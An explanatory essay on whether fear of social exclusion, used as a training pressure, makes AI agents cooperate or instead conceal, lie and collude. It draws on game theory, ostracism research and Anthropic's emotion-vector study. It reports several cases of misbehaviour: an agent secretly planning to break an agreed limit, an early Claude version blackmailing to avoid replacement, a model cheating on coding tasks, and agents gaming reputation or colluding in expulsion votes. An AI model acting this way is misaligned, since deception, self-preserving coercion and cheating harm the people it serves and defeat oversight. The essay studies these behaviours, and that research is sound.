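# Fear of social exclusion as a training pressure on AI agents

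## Exclusion, social dilemmas and the question about AI agents

Social exclusion happens when a group stops dealing with one of its members. Clubs expel people, neighbours shun them, and the authorities ban dangerous drivers from the road. Some animals do something similar. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2012) mentions reef fish that stop dealing with a "cleaner" fish when it eats their mucus instead of their parasites. Economists and biologists study exclusion mainly because it may help to explain why anyone cooperates when they would gain more by cheating.

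AI agents can now exclude one another. In some settings where many agents work or trade together, an agent can refuse to deal with another, vote it out, or tell others that it is untrustworthy. *Exclusion* here means any arrangement by which other agents deny an agent future interaction. The question is whether an agent that trains or runs under that threat acquires something like a fear of exclusion, and whether it then cooperates or learns to conceal, lie and gang up on others.

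According to *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), language-model agents increasingly act for people in settings such as budget allocation, shared computing power and negotiations over common resources. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six language models in four one-shot games that reward cheating, and all six cheated throughout. A remedy has to come from outside the agents, and exclusion is an obvious candidate. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), more than 100 contributors from 13 countries call for research on reputation mechanisms for agents and on institutions that sanction unacceptable behaviour.

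### Agents and how they learn

An AI agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that change them. Many agents learn by *reinforcement learning*, which is trial and error with a score. The standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes this as a loop. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current state of its environment and picks an action. It then receives a number, called the *reward*, and a new state. The agent chooses using its *policy*, which gives a probability for each possible action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward, without showing the agent the right action.

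An agent learns to do whatever earns reward, which can differ from what its designer intended. In the textbook's example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. Likewise, an agent that loses reward when others exclude it has a reason to avoid exclusion, but not necessarily a reason to cooperate.

Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. In the textbook's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the agent maximises the expected value of a *discounted return*,

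G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0 the agent is "myopic": only the next reward counts. As γ approaches 1 it becomes farsighted. A steady reward of 1 per step has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which comes to 10 when γ is 0.9 and to 100 when γ is 0.99. That sum is also what permanent exclusion would cost an agent that can earn nothing outside the group. So exclusion needs no special penalty in order to hurt (in the thin sense of lowering the return), since the excluded agent simply collects less from then on. But it works only on agents for which the future counts. A myopic agent has no reason to avoid it.

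A *language-model agent* is a language model connected to a program that lets it act. The model only turns text into more text. The program writes a prompt describing the situation, then carries out the model's reply, which may be a message to send, a software tool to run or a vote to cast. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes a game that the agents win if they shrink their group to a given size before the rounds run out. In every reply, an agent must vote to remove another agent, list agents to contact and write a message for them. An agent that receives enough votes stops participating.

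The program around the model can be fairly elaborate. Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, built simulated players from GPT-4o and a chain of preliminary questions. Before each decision, the model summarised the agent's memory of past rounds and assessed the current situation. In fuller versions, the model also answered questions about what kind of person the agent was, how its partners might respond, or which strategy would earn the most over time. These answers went into the final prompt, and the model's reply was the agent's move.

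A threat of exclusion can influence a language-model agent in two ways. Developers can train the model with reinforcement learning in an environment where exclusion reduces its reward, which changes the model itself. Or they can leave the model unchanged and let the threat appear in the prompt or in the agent's record of earlier rounds. Any change in behavior is then a response to that text, and may disappear when the text is removed.

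### Social dilemmas

Exclusion matters most in a *social dilemma*, a situation in which each agent gains by defecting (the usual word for cheating or holding back) but all do worse if all defect. The best-known case is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, neither knowing the other's choice. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave reinforcement learners a version with these payoffs to the player whose choice is on the left:

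| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 4 | 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting brings 4 instead of 3. If the other defects, defecting brings 1 instead of 0. Defecting pays better either way, so two players who reason like this end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. (Theorists sometimes call the pull of the 4 "greed" and the wish to avoid the 0 "fear". This is a technical use of the word and has nothing to do with fear of exclusion.)

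The *public goods game* extends the problem to a group. In *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014) had people play it in groups of four. Each player received 10 points per round and decided how many to put into a common fund. The experimenters doubled the fund and split it equally among all four players, whether or not they had contributed. If everyone gives everything, the fund doubles from 40 points to 80 and each player gets 20. If one player keeps her 10 and the others give everything, the fund doubles from 30 to 60 and each player gets 15, so the free-rider finishes with 25 and the others with 15. If nobody gives anything, everyone finishes with 10.

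Each point a player contributes returns r/n points to her, where r is the multiplier and n is the group size. Here that is half a point. Sasaki and Uchida write the net cost of contributing c points as c(1 − r/n). For 10 points, the net cost is 5, the difference between the free-rider's 25 points and the 20 she would have had by contributing. The dilemma exists only while r is greater than 1 and smaller than n. If r were larger than n, a player would get back more than one point for each point she contributed.

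Cooperating is a single move in both games, but in most of life it takes many actions over time. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) therefore introduced the *sequential social dilemma*, a social dilemma that unfolds over many steps in a simulated world, where an agent has to learn a policy that amounts to cooperating or defecting. Such a policy can be more or less cooperative, so researchers must choose a measure, such as how often an agent attacks its rivals, and a cut-off between cooperation and defection.

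### Ways of shutting an agent out

*Expulsion* removes a member from a group, temporarily or permanently, by a vote or a rule. In one version of the game that Feinberg and colleagues ran, two anonymous votes were enough to bar a player from the next round. When Cross and colleagues repeated that experiment with language-model agents, the barred agent earned nothing for that round.

In *partner refusal*, one agent chooses not to interact with another, without any group decision. This can happen before a partnership or during one. In *Entry or Exit?*, Nosenzo and Tufano (2015) separate the freedom to choose whom to join from the freedom to leave, which can serve as a threat against a free-rider. Refusal can also be partial. Anastassacos and colleagues trained learners that each picked a partner every round after seeing everyone's latest move, and a chosen agent could not decline. An unpopular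 agent therefore still played the games it started itself and lost only those that others would have started with it.

Denial can also be based on *reputation*, meaning information about an agent's past conduct that reaches agents who did not witness it. This allows strangers to turn an agent away. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an existing system of this kind for AI agents. The system, ERC-8004, is a protocol that keeps public registries of agents and of feedback about them on blockchains (shared public ledgers), so that an agent can look up an unknown counterpart before doing business with it. Reputation does not always let agents exclude one another, though. In the reputation games of Tewolde and colleagues, players see each new partner's record and can respond to a bad one by defecting, but they cannot refuse to play.

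*Costly punishment* takes something from the target but, unlike exclusion, leaves the target in the group. In another simulation by Cross and colleagues, an onlooker could pay $2 to take $6 from a player who had refused to share. *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (2022) makes the same distinction, between a fixed fine and the loss of every benefit the group provides.

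A punisher also gives up points for no immediate return, while an excluder may gain some because fewer players share the pot. In the example above, with three contributors and one free-rider, splitting the 60 points among four players gives each 15, but excluding the free-rider raises each contributor's share to 20. Sasaki and Uchida call exclusion "self-serving" for this reason, and in their model it can take hold in a population of free-riders where costly punishment cannot. The gain depends on the rules, and Feinberg's team removed it by lowering the multiplier to 1.5 whenever a group shrank to three, so that three full contributors earned 15 points each with or without the free-rider.

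### The hopeful argument and its rival

If exclusion is so effective a sanction, perhaps it could make AI agents trustworthy. The argument for this hope has four steps:

1. Exclusion costs the agent something its training rewards.
2. The agent can learn that its conduct brings exclusion.
3. Cooperating is the agent's cheapest way to avoid exclusion.
4. The habit of cooperating holds where exclusion cannot follow.

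The first step depends on how much future rewards count and on what the agent could earn elsewhere. The second requires the others to notice defection and respond to it fairly consistently, because an agent can't learn from being excluded at random. In the public goods game, full cooperation lowers an agent's payoff by 5 points a round, so the third step holds there only if exclusion would lower it by more and no other way of staying in the group would lower it by less. Developers would most like the fourth step to hold, because nobody can watch everything an agent does.

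The threat of exclusion does seem to make people more cooperative. The 216 participants in the study by Feinberg and colleagues each played three games of six rounds and could give up to 60 points per game. They gave 17.5 on average in the plain game, 29.8 when players could send notes about one another to future partners, and 42.9 when the recipients of those notes could also vote someone out. Giving was higher even before anyone had been excluded. In the first round, people gave 6.8 points with the vote available and 4.9 in the plain game. Excluded players later gave about as much as those who had never been excluded. But players had little room to fake cooperation, because after every round the computer showed them exactly what the others in their group had contributed.

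According to the rival view, exclusion does harm agents, and they can learn what brings it on, but cooperating is not the easiest way to avoid it and the habit of cooperating does not last. On this view, an agent under threat only needs to keep the others from excluding it, and it may be easier to look cooperative, or to control who gets excluded, than to cooperate.

*Social Priors* (2026) gives an example of an agent looking cooperative. Five language-model agents share a fishery, and one of them, Luke, runs on a model that the researchers had trained to be antisocial. In the first month Luke catches 30 tons while each of the others catches 10. When the others object, Luke agrees to a limit of 10 tons, then privately plans to catch 12. Because Luke's model was deliberately trained to be antisocial, the case does not show that a threat of exclusion would produce this behavior. It does show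 how easily an agent can agree to a limit it plans to break. Records of conduct can also be easy to fake. Xiong and colleagues found that reputation in the ERC-8004 registry can be manipulated at minimal cost, and that between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, showed signs of coordinated fake identities. Human operators may well be behind most of that, but an agent that learns by trial and error could also learn to manipulate its rating if its reward depended on it.

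Players can also protect themselves by controlling who gets excluded. Where two votes out of four are enough to bar a player, any two players who act together can bar whomever they like. They may have a motive to do so even when everyone cooperates. If all four players have contributed and the doubled fund of 80 stays intact, removing one of them raises each remaining player's share from 20 to almost 27. Sasaki and Uchida noticed this incentive and ran preliminary simulations with players who exclude cooperators as well as free-riders. These players often lost ground to the rest, but the simulated players followed fixed strategies and could not form alliances.

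On the rival view, an agent that has learned to avoid exclusion has no reason to keep cooperating once exclusion is impossible. People behaved this way in *Cooperation Under the Threat of Expulsion in a Public Goods Experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2004), where groups could vote to expel members. Contributions rose to nearly 100% of what people had, then fell very sharply in the last period, when expulsion was no longer a threat. Those who expect the habit of cooperation to last can reply that these people knew exactly when the threat would end, whereas an agent that has cooperated through thousands of training episodes may continue without checking whether it can still be excluded.

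## What fear of exclusion could mean in a machine

An agent that keeps cooperating after the threat of exclusion has ended may do so out of habit, out of something like dread, or because it doesn't know the threat has ended. The word "fear" could cover all three. It also carries associations from human psychology, which has a large literature on how people react to being excluded.

### How people react to exclusion

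The standard experiment is *Cyberball*, a computer game of catch introduced in 2000. A participant believes that she is playing with two or more other people, but a program controls them. They either throw her the ball twice and then never again, or give her a fair share of the throws. Afterwards she usually answers questions about her mood and four psychological needs: belonging, self-esteem, control and a sense that her existence means something. *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015) combined 120 of these studies, with 11,869 participants. On average, excluded and included players differed by more than 1.4 standard deviations, which is a large effect. It held across ages, genders, countries and game lengths.

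Kipling Williams, one of the psychologists behind Cyberball, explains such results with his *need-threat model*. Exclusion first threatens the four needs, and *Ostracism* (Williams, 2007) says people detect this threat by reflex. Next, they think about what happened and try to satisfy the needs again. If exclusion continues for months or years and nothing helps, they become resigned and may feel depressed and helpless. Williams expected the first reaction to be much the same whatever the circumstances. The evidence for this is weak, because Hartgerink's team found that circumstances could change the earliest measurements as well as the later ones.

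It is also unclear how much exclusion hurts. *Rejection Elicits Emotional Reactions but Neither Causes Immediate Distress nor Lowers Self-Esteem* (2009) combined 192 studies of rejection, ostracism and similar treatment, and found that rejected people typically ended up feeling little positive or negative emotion. Their self-esteem was no lower than that of neutral controls, while acceptance raised self-esteem moderately. Cyberball compares excluded players with included ones, so part of its large effect may come from inclusion making people feel better.

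People respond to exclusion in very different ways. *Motivations for responses to ostracism* (Wesselmann, Ren and Williams, 2015) reviews experiments in which excluded participants worked harder on group tasks and became easier to influence. In other experiments they became aggressive, for example by making someone eat hot sauce, even when that person had not excluded them. Williams suggests that helpfulness can win back belonging and self-esteem, whereas hostility restores control and meaning by forcing others to take notice. People who see no way back into the group should therefore lean towards hostility. In one experiment that supports this account, restoring excluded participants' sense of control reduced their aggression to the level of included participants. People who are repeatedly excluded may withdraw altogether. A weakness of this research is that experimenters often offered only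 one way to respond, so participants who could only hand out hot sauce had no way to show whether they would have preferred to make friends.

The *multimotive model* of Smart Richman and Leary covers all three reactions. How a person reacts depends on how she interprets the rejection: how much she loses by it, whether she has other relationships to turn to, whether she can repair this one, how much she values it, how long the rejection has gone on and whether it seems unfair. According to the model, rejection that seems unfair and beyond repair should provoke aggression, and rejection that brings a large loss should encourage friendliness. Stubbs-Richardson, Sinclair and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Rejection Trigger Aggression?*, tested the model on two samples of high school students (374 and 231) who had experienced aggression from their peers, a broader category than exclusion. The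 model fitted the data less well than one that allowed every interpretation to influence every reaction. Students who felt they had lost a lot through the rejection tended to withdraw instead of becoming friendlier. The best predictor of hostility was the belief that a group was acting against the student's own group, an interpretation that the researchers had added themselves.

Outside the laboratory, people who are excluded seem most often to want to withdraw. *Ostracism in Everyday Life* (Büttner, Ren and colleagues, 2024) drew on reports that 323 Americans made on their phones over two weeks whenever someone excluded or ignored them. Right afterwards, they rated their wish to be alone at 4.35 out of 7 on average, their wish to help someone at 2.76 and their wish to hurt someone at 1.44. The more an incident threatened their needs, the more they wanted to withdraw or lash out and the less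 they wanted to help or talk. A second study asked 272 British participants several times a day what they had done in the past hour. Stronger threat again went with more withdrawal and less helping, but not with significantly more antisocial behaviour. These are correlations, so they don't show that the threat caused the behaviour.

Nearly all of this research is about people who have already been excluded, but fear of exclusion comes beforehand. The closest evidence is about people who are anxious by temperament. In experiments that Büttner and colleagues cite, participants learned that someone did not want to work with them. Those with little fear of negative evaluation then became more generous to other participants, unlike those with a lot of it. Wesselmann and colleagues also report that socially anxious people respond less helpfully to exclusion. So even in humans, more fear of exclusion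 does not reliably lead to more cooperation.

### Three senses of fear

*Learned avoidance* is behaviour that avoids exclusion because exclusion lowers expected reward, and that stops when the agent knows the threat is gone. If an agent's fear is only learned avoidance, it should cooperate more when exclusion would lower its reward more or when others are more likely to notice a defection, and it should stop cooperating in a round where nobody can exclude it. Cooperation that never depended on the threat counts against learned avoidance. So does cooperation that continues after the threat is gone, but only if the agent knows it is gone. A simple reinforcement learner may receive no input that distinguishes rounds with exclusion from rounds without it, in which case its behaviour can't change as soon as the threat is removed, whatever the cause of that behaviour.

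*General aversion* is a disposition to avoid exclusion even when exclusion would do the agent no harm or could not happen. Suppose an agent earns one point per round in its group and would earn the same outside it. An agent with only learned avoidance would not give up half a point to prevent its own expulsion once it understood the payoffs. An agent that keeps giving up points to stay, and does so in games unlike the ones it trained on, has a general aversion. If it stops after a few rounds outside the group have shown it that it earns just as much there, it was probably only mistaken about what it would lose.

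A general aversion to exclusion would not by itself produce the lasting habit of cooperation that the hopeful argument depends on. An agent with this aversion might instead flatter the others or hide its defections, and carry those habits into new settings.

An *emotion-like state* is an internal representation of an emotion concept that changes a model's behaviour, whether or not the model feels anything. To show that a model fears exclusion in this sense, researchers would need to find a representation of fear that becomes active when exclusion threatens, then show that strengthening or weakening it changes the model's conduct. The representation would also have to respond to the threat itself, not only to words like "rejected". The model's own statements are weak evidence either way, because human writing is full of people saying they are afraid, and a model trained on it can produce the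 same sentences.

An agent can be afraid in one sense but not in another. A program that looks up its moves in a small table can learn to avoid exclusion without having any concept of fear. A language model could represent fear and act on it for the length of a paragraph without having any lasting disposition to avoid exclusion.

### Cyberball with language models

In *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran Cyberball with 20 agents built on the language model Llama-3-70B. The game had 12 throws; excluded agents got the ball only in the first two rounds, while included agents got a third of all throws. Each agent then answered a questionnaire like the ones given to people, on a scale from 0 to 9.

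The basic agents, which could remember, plan and reflect on their memories, gave similar answers on most questions whether or not the others had excluded them. Adding an emotion module lowered the mood scores of excluded agents but left most of their other scores much the same. With a module for imagining past and future scenes, excluded agents tended to picture the others throwing them the ball, and reported better moods. Only a module that had agents consider their own image and how others saw them produced the human pattern of lower scores for belonging, self-esteem, control and meaning.

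These results show that a suitable program around a language model can reproduce human questionnaire answers, but they are poor evidence for any of the three senses of fear. The agents were not trying to avert exclusion, and nobody examined the model's internal workings. The successful module also directed the agent's attention to what the questionnaire measured. The model may have learned the expected result from its training data, since at least 200 published papers had used Cyberball by the time of Hartgerink's review. Prompting agents to reflect on emotion does not reliably reproduce human responses to ostracism either, since it failed to do so in a different experiment.

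### Hard cases

An agent that remembers nothing from one task to the next can't brood over an exclusion or become resigned in Williams's sense. It can still have learned avoidance or a general aversion, because these are stored in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which stay the same between tasks. But training can produce them only if the return includes the loss from exclusion. If a defection in one task leads to exclusion in the next, and training scores each task separately, the loss doesn't count against the defection, so the agent can't learn from it to avoid defecting.

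Developers can give such an agent a log of its earlier tasks. Zare (2026) argues in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that a log is not yet a memory in the full sense. To be remembered in that sense, a past event must change how the agent evaluates things from then on, not only add text to its prompt. By that standard, an agent that becomes cautious when it reads "the group expelled you yesterday", and reckless again when someone deletes the line, has only responded to the text.

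A model writing the part of a girl whose friends have dropped her may represent her fear quite accurately, because that helps it write her lines. As Zare points out, representing a fictional character's fear does not make the fear the model's own. Researchers could test for the difference outside the story, for instance by checking whether the model then behaves differently in a game where other agents can expel it. The distinction between a character's fear and the model's own is blurry, though, because the helpful assistant is also a role that developers train the model to play. A fear that appears only in that role may still matter a great deal, because people use the model in that role.

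An agent that cooperates to avoid exclusion only while others are watching looks like it has learned avoidance, since the others cannot exclude it for a defection they don't detect. It could also have an emotion-like state that switches on when an observer appears. An agent that cooperates while apparently alone is harder to interpret, because it may have a general aversion or may suspect that the experimenter is watching. To tell these apart, researchers would have to make the privacy progressively more convincing and see whether cooperation falls.

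### Conformity, guilt and avoiding shutdown

Other motives, such as *conformity*, can produce the same behaviour as fear of exclusion. Conforming means doing what the majority does, which in many groups is also the safest way to stay in. Dong and colleagues ran a further experiment in which following the majority was also the way to avoid exclusion. Ten agents each watched three players throw a ball among themselves and leave out a fourth. When an agent joined the game, it could throw to the outcast, but the three would then ostracise it too. Nine of the ten threw to the outcast at first. When the ball came back to them after several rounds, only two still did. The other eight threw to the excluders and gave reasons such as group harmony and wanting the others to accept them. That could be fear of exclusion, but an agent that merely copied the majority would have done the same. Letting agents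 help the outcast without penalty would separate the explanations, as would having the group expel members for following the majority.

*Guilt* concerns something the agent has done, whether or not anyone knows. Zare distinguishes it from embarrassment, which needs an audience, and from shame, which is about the self rather than the act. An agent moved by something like guilt should make amends even for a defection that nobody could discover. An agent that fears exclusion has no reason to, and might prefer not to draw attention to the defection. Developers who want agents to cooperate even when unobserved would presumably prefer the agent that makes amends.

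*Avoiding shutdown* means continuing to run. An excluded agent still runs but has fewer partners, or none. Experiments can easily confuse exclusion with shutdown. In the language-model game, an agent stops participating once it has received enough votes, so an agent that resists expulsion may be resisting a kind of shutdown. A test could separate the two by moving expelled agents to another group, where they keep playing. An agent that resisted expulsion only to avoid shutdown should then stop resisting.

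### Trained or inherited

A fear of exclusion is *trainable* if a reward can produce it, and *emergent* if it appears without a reward aimed at it. An emergent fear could come from human text, because language models learn from large amounts of writing about people who dread rejection and may reproduce the pattern in similar situations. It could also be a by-product of another goal. An agent told to sell as many tickets as possible has a reason to stay on good terms with its buyers, even if no one rewarded it for doing so.

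Researchers could distinguish these origins by making comparisons. If an agent avoids exclusion after training in games that include it, but not after training in the same games without it, the reward is responsible. If the avoidance is a by-product of pursuing a goal that requires partners, it should disappear when the goal no longer requires them. A fear inherited from human text should be present before training in groups, and should resemble human fear in ways unrelated to reward, such as being stronger when the rejection seems unfair. In practice, a model could well inherit the concept of fear from text and then learn through training when to act on it.

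### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of inherited emotion concepts. Researchers at Anthropic studied the company's own Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading language model at the time. They searched the model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce for each word or piece of a word, for directions that correspond to emotions.

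They started with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics about a character who experiences that emotion. The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations over each story, skipping the opening, where the emotion might not yet be apparent. The *emotion vector* for an emotion e is essentially a difference between averages:

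vₑ = mₑ − m

Here mₑ is the average activation for stories about e, and m is the average across all emotions. Subtracting m removes what the stories have in common. The researchers also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text, to reduce the influence of unrelated features.

Researchers can read a vector by measuring how strongly the model's current activations point in its direction. They can also *steer* with it by adding some of it to the activations or subtracting some as the model runs, then watching what the model does.

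To check that the vectors responded to meaning rather than particular words, the team wrote prompts in which only a number changed. In one, a user says she has taken a dose of Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose towards dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active. In another, the user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. The "terrified" vector was already more active at 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg while the model was processing her cheerful message, so it was evidently responding to the danger and not to her mood.

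The experiment closest to exclusion was about replacement. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, describes how an early, unreleased version of the model played an email assistant called Alex. Alex learns from company emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The model resorted to blackmail 22% of the time across a set of similar scenarios, though the released version rarely does. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose as the model considered how little time it had left and decided on blackmail, then returned to normal when it went back to routine emails.

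Steering showed that the vectors causally affected the behaviour. Adding "desperate" made blackmail more common, and adding "calm" made it less common. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail, as if the model had lost some hesitation. A threat of exclusion meant to keep agents in line could plausibly produce desperation, nervousness or both, but in this test desperation encouraged misconduct while nervousness seemed to restrain it.

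The study also included programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly. Adding "desperate" made it cheat more often, sometimes in methodical prose with no sign of emotion. So an agent's writing may not reveal the state that is influencing it.

According to both accounts, the vectors represent whatever emotion is relevant to the current or upcoming text, whoever it belongs to, rather than a lasting mood. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector first rose when the model read a desperate email from the executive, and only later in connection with Alex's own situation. When Claude writes a story, the vectors track the character's emotions and may return to those of Claude's own role at the end. A model can keep track of an emotion over longer text by looking back at earlier passages. But Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence of a persistent emotional state in the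 assistant's activity, so a standing fear of exclusion would need some other basis. The fear might be stored in the weights, or the model might rebuild it each time from a record of the threat.

Anthropic reports that the model inherits the vectors from its initial training on text and that later training changes when they become active. In Sonnet 4.5, for example, later training increased the activity of the "gloomy" and "reflective" vectors and reduced that of "enthusiastic". This fits the mixed view that the concept of fear is emergent and its use is partly trainable.

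### Concepts of emotion and emotions

The researchers call these patterns "functional emotions" and say that they imply nothing about whether the model feels anything. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that even this term goes too far. In their view, an emotion has to interpret a situation in context and reorganise how the whole system responds, though it doesn't require a body or conscious feeling. When a person becomes afraid, her attention narrows, her decisions speed up and her body prepares to act, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude does some of the interpreting, but not that it reorganises anything, because the vectors alter its output in the same way as any other feature of the context would.

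They also object to the idea that each emotion has its own consistent signature. Brain-imaging studies have generally failed to find one in people, since the same emotion produces different patterns on different occasions. A consistent "afraid" vector therefore looks to them more like a representation of the word's meaning than like fear.

The steering results are still hard to dismiss. Goldenberg and Gross themselves acknowledge that steering the model toward "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, and that steering it the other way lowered the rate to 0%. A representation with this effect counts as an emotion-like state in the sense used here, even if it is only a concept. Their criticism does rule out inferring that a model with an active fear vector will behave as a frightened person would. They are right that a language model performs a fixed sequence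 of computations for each word, but the parts of the text it draws on depend on its activations. Researchers could therefore test part of the dispute by checking whether steering with "afraid" narrows that selection to the source of the threat, and for how long.

Zare accepts that the vectors influence behaviour but would attribute an emotion to the agent itself only if it also had something at stake, continuity over time, and a stable model of the self that connects past events with lasting values. A robot has something at stake when its battery is low, for example, because that limits what it can do, whereas a language model can ignore or contradict a sentence about a low battery. Exclusion only partly meets the requirement of having something at stake. An expelled agent loses its partners whatever its prompt says, but a language model may register the loss only if someone describes it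 in the text.

Zare borrows Aristotle's distinction between a person who acts well because she wants to and one who acts well against her inclination. Their conduct looks the same until circumstances change. This distinction bears on the last step of the hopeful argument. In an AI system, Zare suggests looking for dispositions that persist when the wording or incentives change and when nobody is there to approve. Testing whether cooperation persists after training under threat is a way to look for such dispositions.

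Neither the blackmail scenario nor the programming tasks involve other agents that can exclude the model, so they don't show whether exclusion activates the "afraid" vector, the "desperate" vector, or neither very much. To find out, researchers could adapt the Tylenol test by giving a model the same record of a group game each time, changing only the number of votes against the model, and reading the vectors just before its next move. A second version, with the votes directed at another player, would show whether the vectors respond to the model's own standing or to any threat in the text. Steering could then show whether increasing the "afraid" vector makes the model contribute more to the group, lie about its contributions, or vote to remove another player.

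## When the threat of exclusion makes cooperation pay

Learned avoidance can keep an agent cooperating only if the agent loses more from exclusion than it gains by defecting. The first step of the hopeful argument is that exclusion deprives the agent of something its training rewards, and a little algebra gives the minimum loss required.

### The cooperation condition

Suppose an agent belongs to a group whose other members all cooperate. In each round it earns R if it cooperates and a larger amount, T, if it defects. The others discover a defection with probability q, the *detection probability*, and then exclude the agent for good. From then on it earns x per round, its *outside option*. The discount rate, written γ earlier, is d here.

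Defecting once brings in an extra T − R straight away. With probability q, it also costs the agent R − x in every later round. The first of these losses counts for d, the next for d², and so on, and the sum d + d² + d³ + … equals d/(1 − d). So cooperation pays when

q · (R − x) · d/(1 − d) ≥ T − R

or, with both sides multiplied by 1 − d,

d · q · (R − x) ≥ (1 − d) · (T − R)

The same condition applies to an agent that plans to defect in every round until someone catches it, because each undetected defection leaves it in the position it started from.

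In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, T is 4 and R is 3. With d at 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.1. If an excluded agent earns nothing, the left-hand side is 2.7q, so q must be at least 0.037, or one defection noticed in every 27. If the agent can earn 2 elsewhere, q must be at least 0.11. If it can earn 2.9, the left-hand side is only 0.09 even if the others notice every defection, so no detection rate is enough.

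Shorter exclusions are much weaker deterrents. An agent that misses a single round and then returns loses only d · (R − x), so the condition becomes d · q · (R − x) ≥ T − R. With x at 0, the lowest sufficient q is about 0.37, ten times as high as before.

| Outside option | Lowest q, permanent exclusion | Lowest q, exclusion for one round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.037 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.11 | no rate suffices |
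| 2.9 | no rate suffices | no rate suffices |

The discount rate matters about as much. When x is 0 and exclusion is permanent, lowering d from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the lowest sufficient q from 0.037 to 0.33.

All this assumes that nobody excludes a cooperator by mistake. Suppose the others do so with probability f in each round. Then defecting adds only q − f to the agent's risk, and its place in the group is worth less to begin with, since it may lose that place anyway. The condition becomes

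d · (q − f) · (R − x) ≥ (1 − d + d · f) · (T − R)

With x at 0 and a 5% chance of wrongful exclusion, the lowest sufficient q rises from 0.037 to about 0.10.

The condition applies to an agent that already knows the payoffs. A reinforcement learner has to discover them, which could be hard when 26 out of 27 defections go unpunished and the loss from the other one is spread over many later rounds. An agent could also lower q by hiding its actions.

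### Names and a shared future

An excluded agent loses little if it can return immediately under another name. Friedman and Resnick studied this problem among early internet users in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). They retell the case of a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the group found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, which also banished her. She then joined another group, where, at last report, she was claiming to be dying of AIDS.

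In their model, strangers meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma, everyone can look up the history of every name, and some players leave after each round while new ones take their place. The players can't refuse a partner, but they can defect against one with a bad record. If names are permanent, a simple rule keeps everybody cooperating: defect against anyone who broke the rule in the previous round, and cooperate with everyone else, newcomers included. A player who breaks the rule gains 1 point now and loses 2 in the next round if she is still there, so cooperation pays as long as no more than half the players leave each round. (The model has no separate discount rate. The chance of still being around does the same job.)

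This rule fails if players can change names freely, because a player can defect, take a new name and be welcomed as a newcomer. A harsher rule, under which everyone defects forever after any player defects once, still works in theory. But a single malicious player or accidental defection would then end cooperation for the whole population.

Some cooperation survives under a convention that newcomers "pay their dues" by putting up with bad treatment until they have a record. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population with a small but steady rate of mistakes or malice, no equilibrium sustains much more cooperation than this one. Dues make the exclusion in the cooperation condition temporary instead of permanent, so the strength of the threat depends on how badly newcomers are treated. If newcomers earn nothing for one round, an agent that can rename itself needs a q of about 0.37,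 as in the table. Three rounds of dues lower that to about 0.14, but honest newcomers have to go through them too.

An entry fee would let the group trust newcomers, but it shuts out people who would gain little from joining. Friedman and Resnick prefer what they call once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. A certificate provider gives each person one name per arena, not linked to their real identity, and never issues a replacement. With AI agents, the certificate would presumably have to go to whoever runs the agent, because agents are so easy to copy.

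Even a permanent name is of little use if an agent has no future interactions with the others. An agent that someone starts for one job and then deletes effectively has a d of 0, however well the others remember it.

### Deterring an agent and containing it

Many AI agents keep no memory from one interaction to the next, so an agent may not know that it has just been sanctioned. Johnson (2026) addresses this problem in *Deliberative Curation*, which proposes rules for agents that jointly maintain a store of knowledge by submitting, reviewing and disputing entries. The paper concludes that sanctions must be access controls that the system enforces, because it can't rely on agents learning from them.

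The protocol's sanctions run from warnings through rate limits and suspension to a ban, and Johnson gives them two functions, *deterrence* and *containment*. They deter when an agent that remembers, or an operator who pays attention, sees the penalties mount and has a reason to change course. If the agent forgets and its operator is inattentive, the sanctions can still contain the agent, since a rate limit slows it down and a suspension stops it from doing further damage. The cooperation condition concerns only deterrence, because containment takes away an agent's opportunity to defect without making it more inclined to cooperate.

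The threat of exclusion may still deter a forgetful agent. The agent may have learned during training to avoid exclusion, and Johnson's protocol lets agents look up the rules and their own standing before they act. But a ban that starts after the current task can't deter an agent that has no goals beyond that task.

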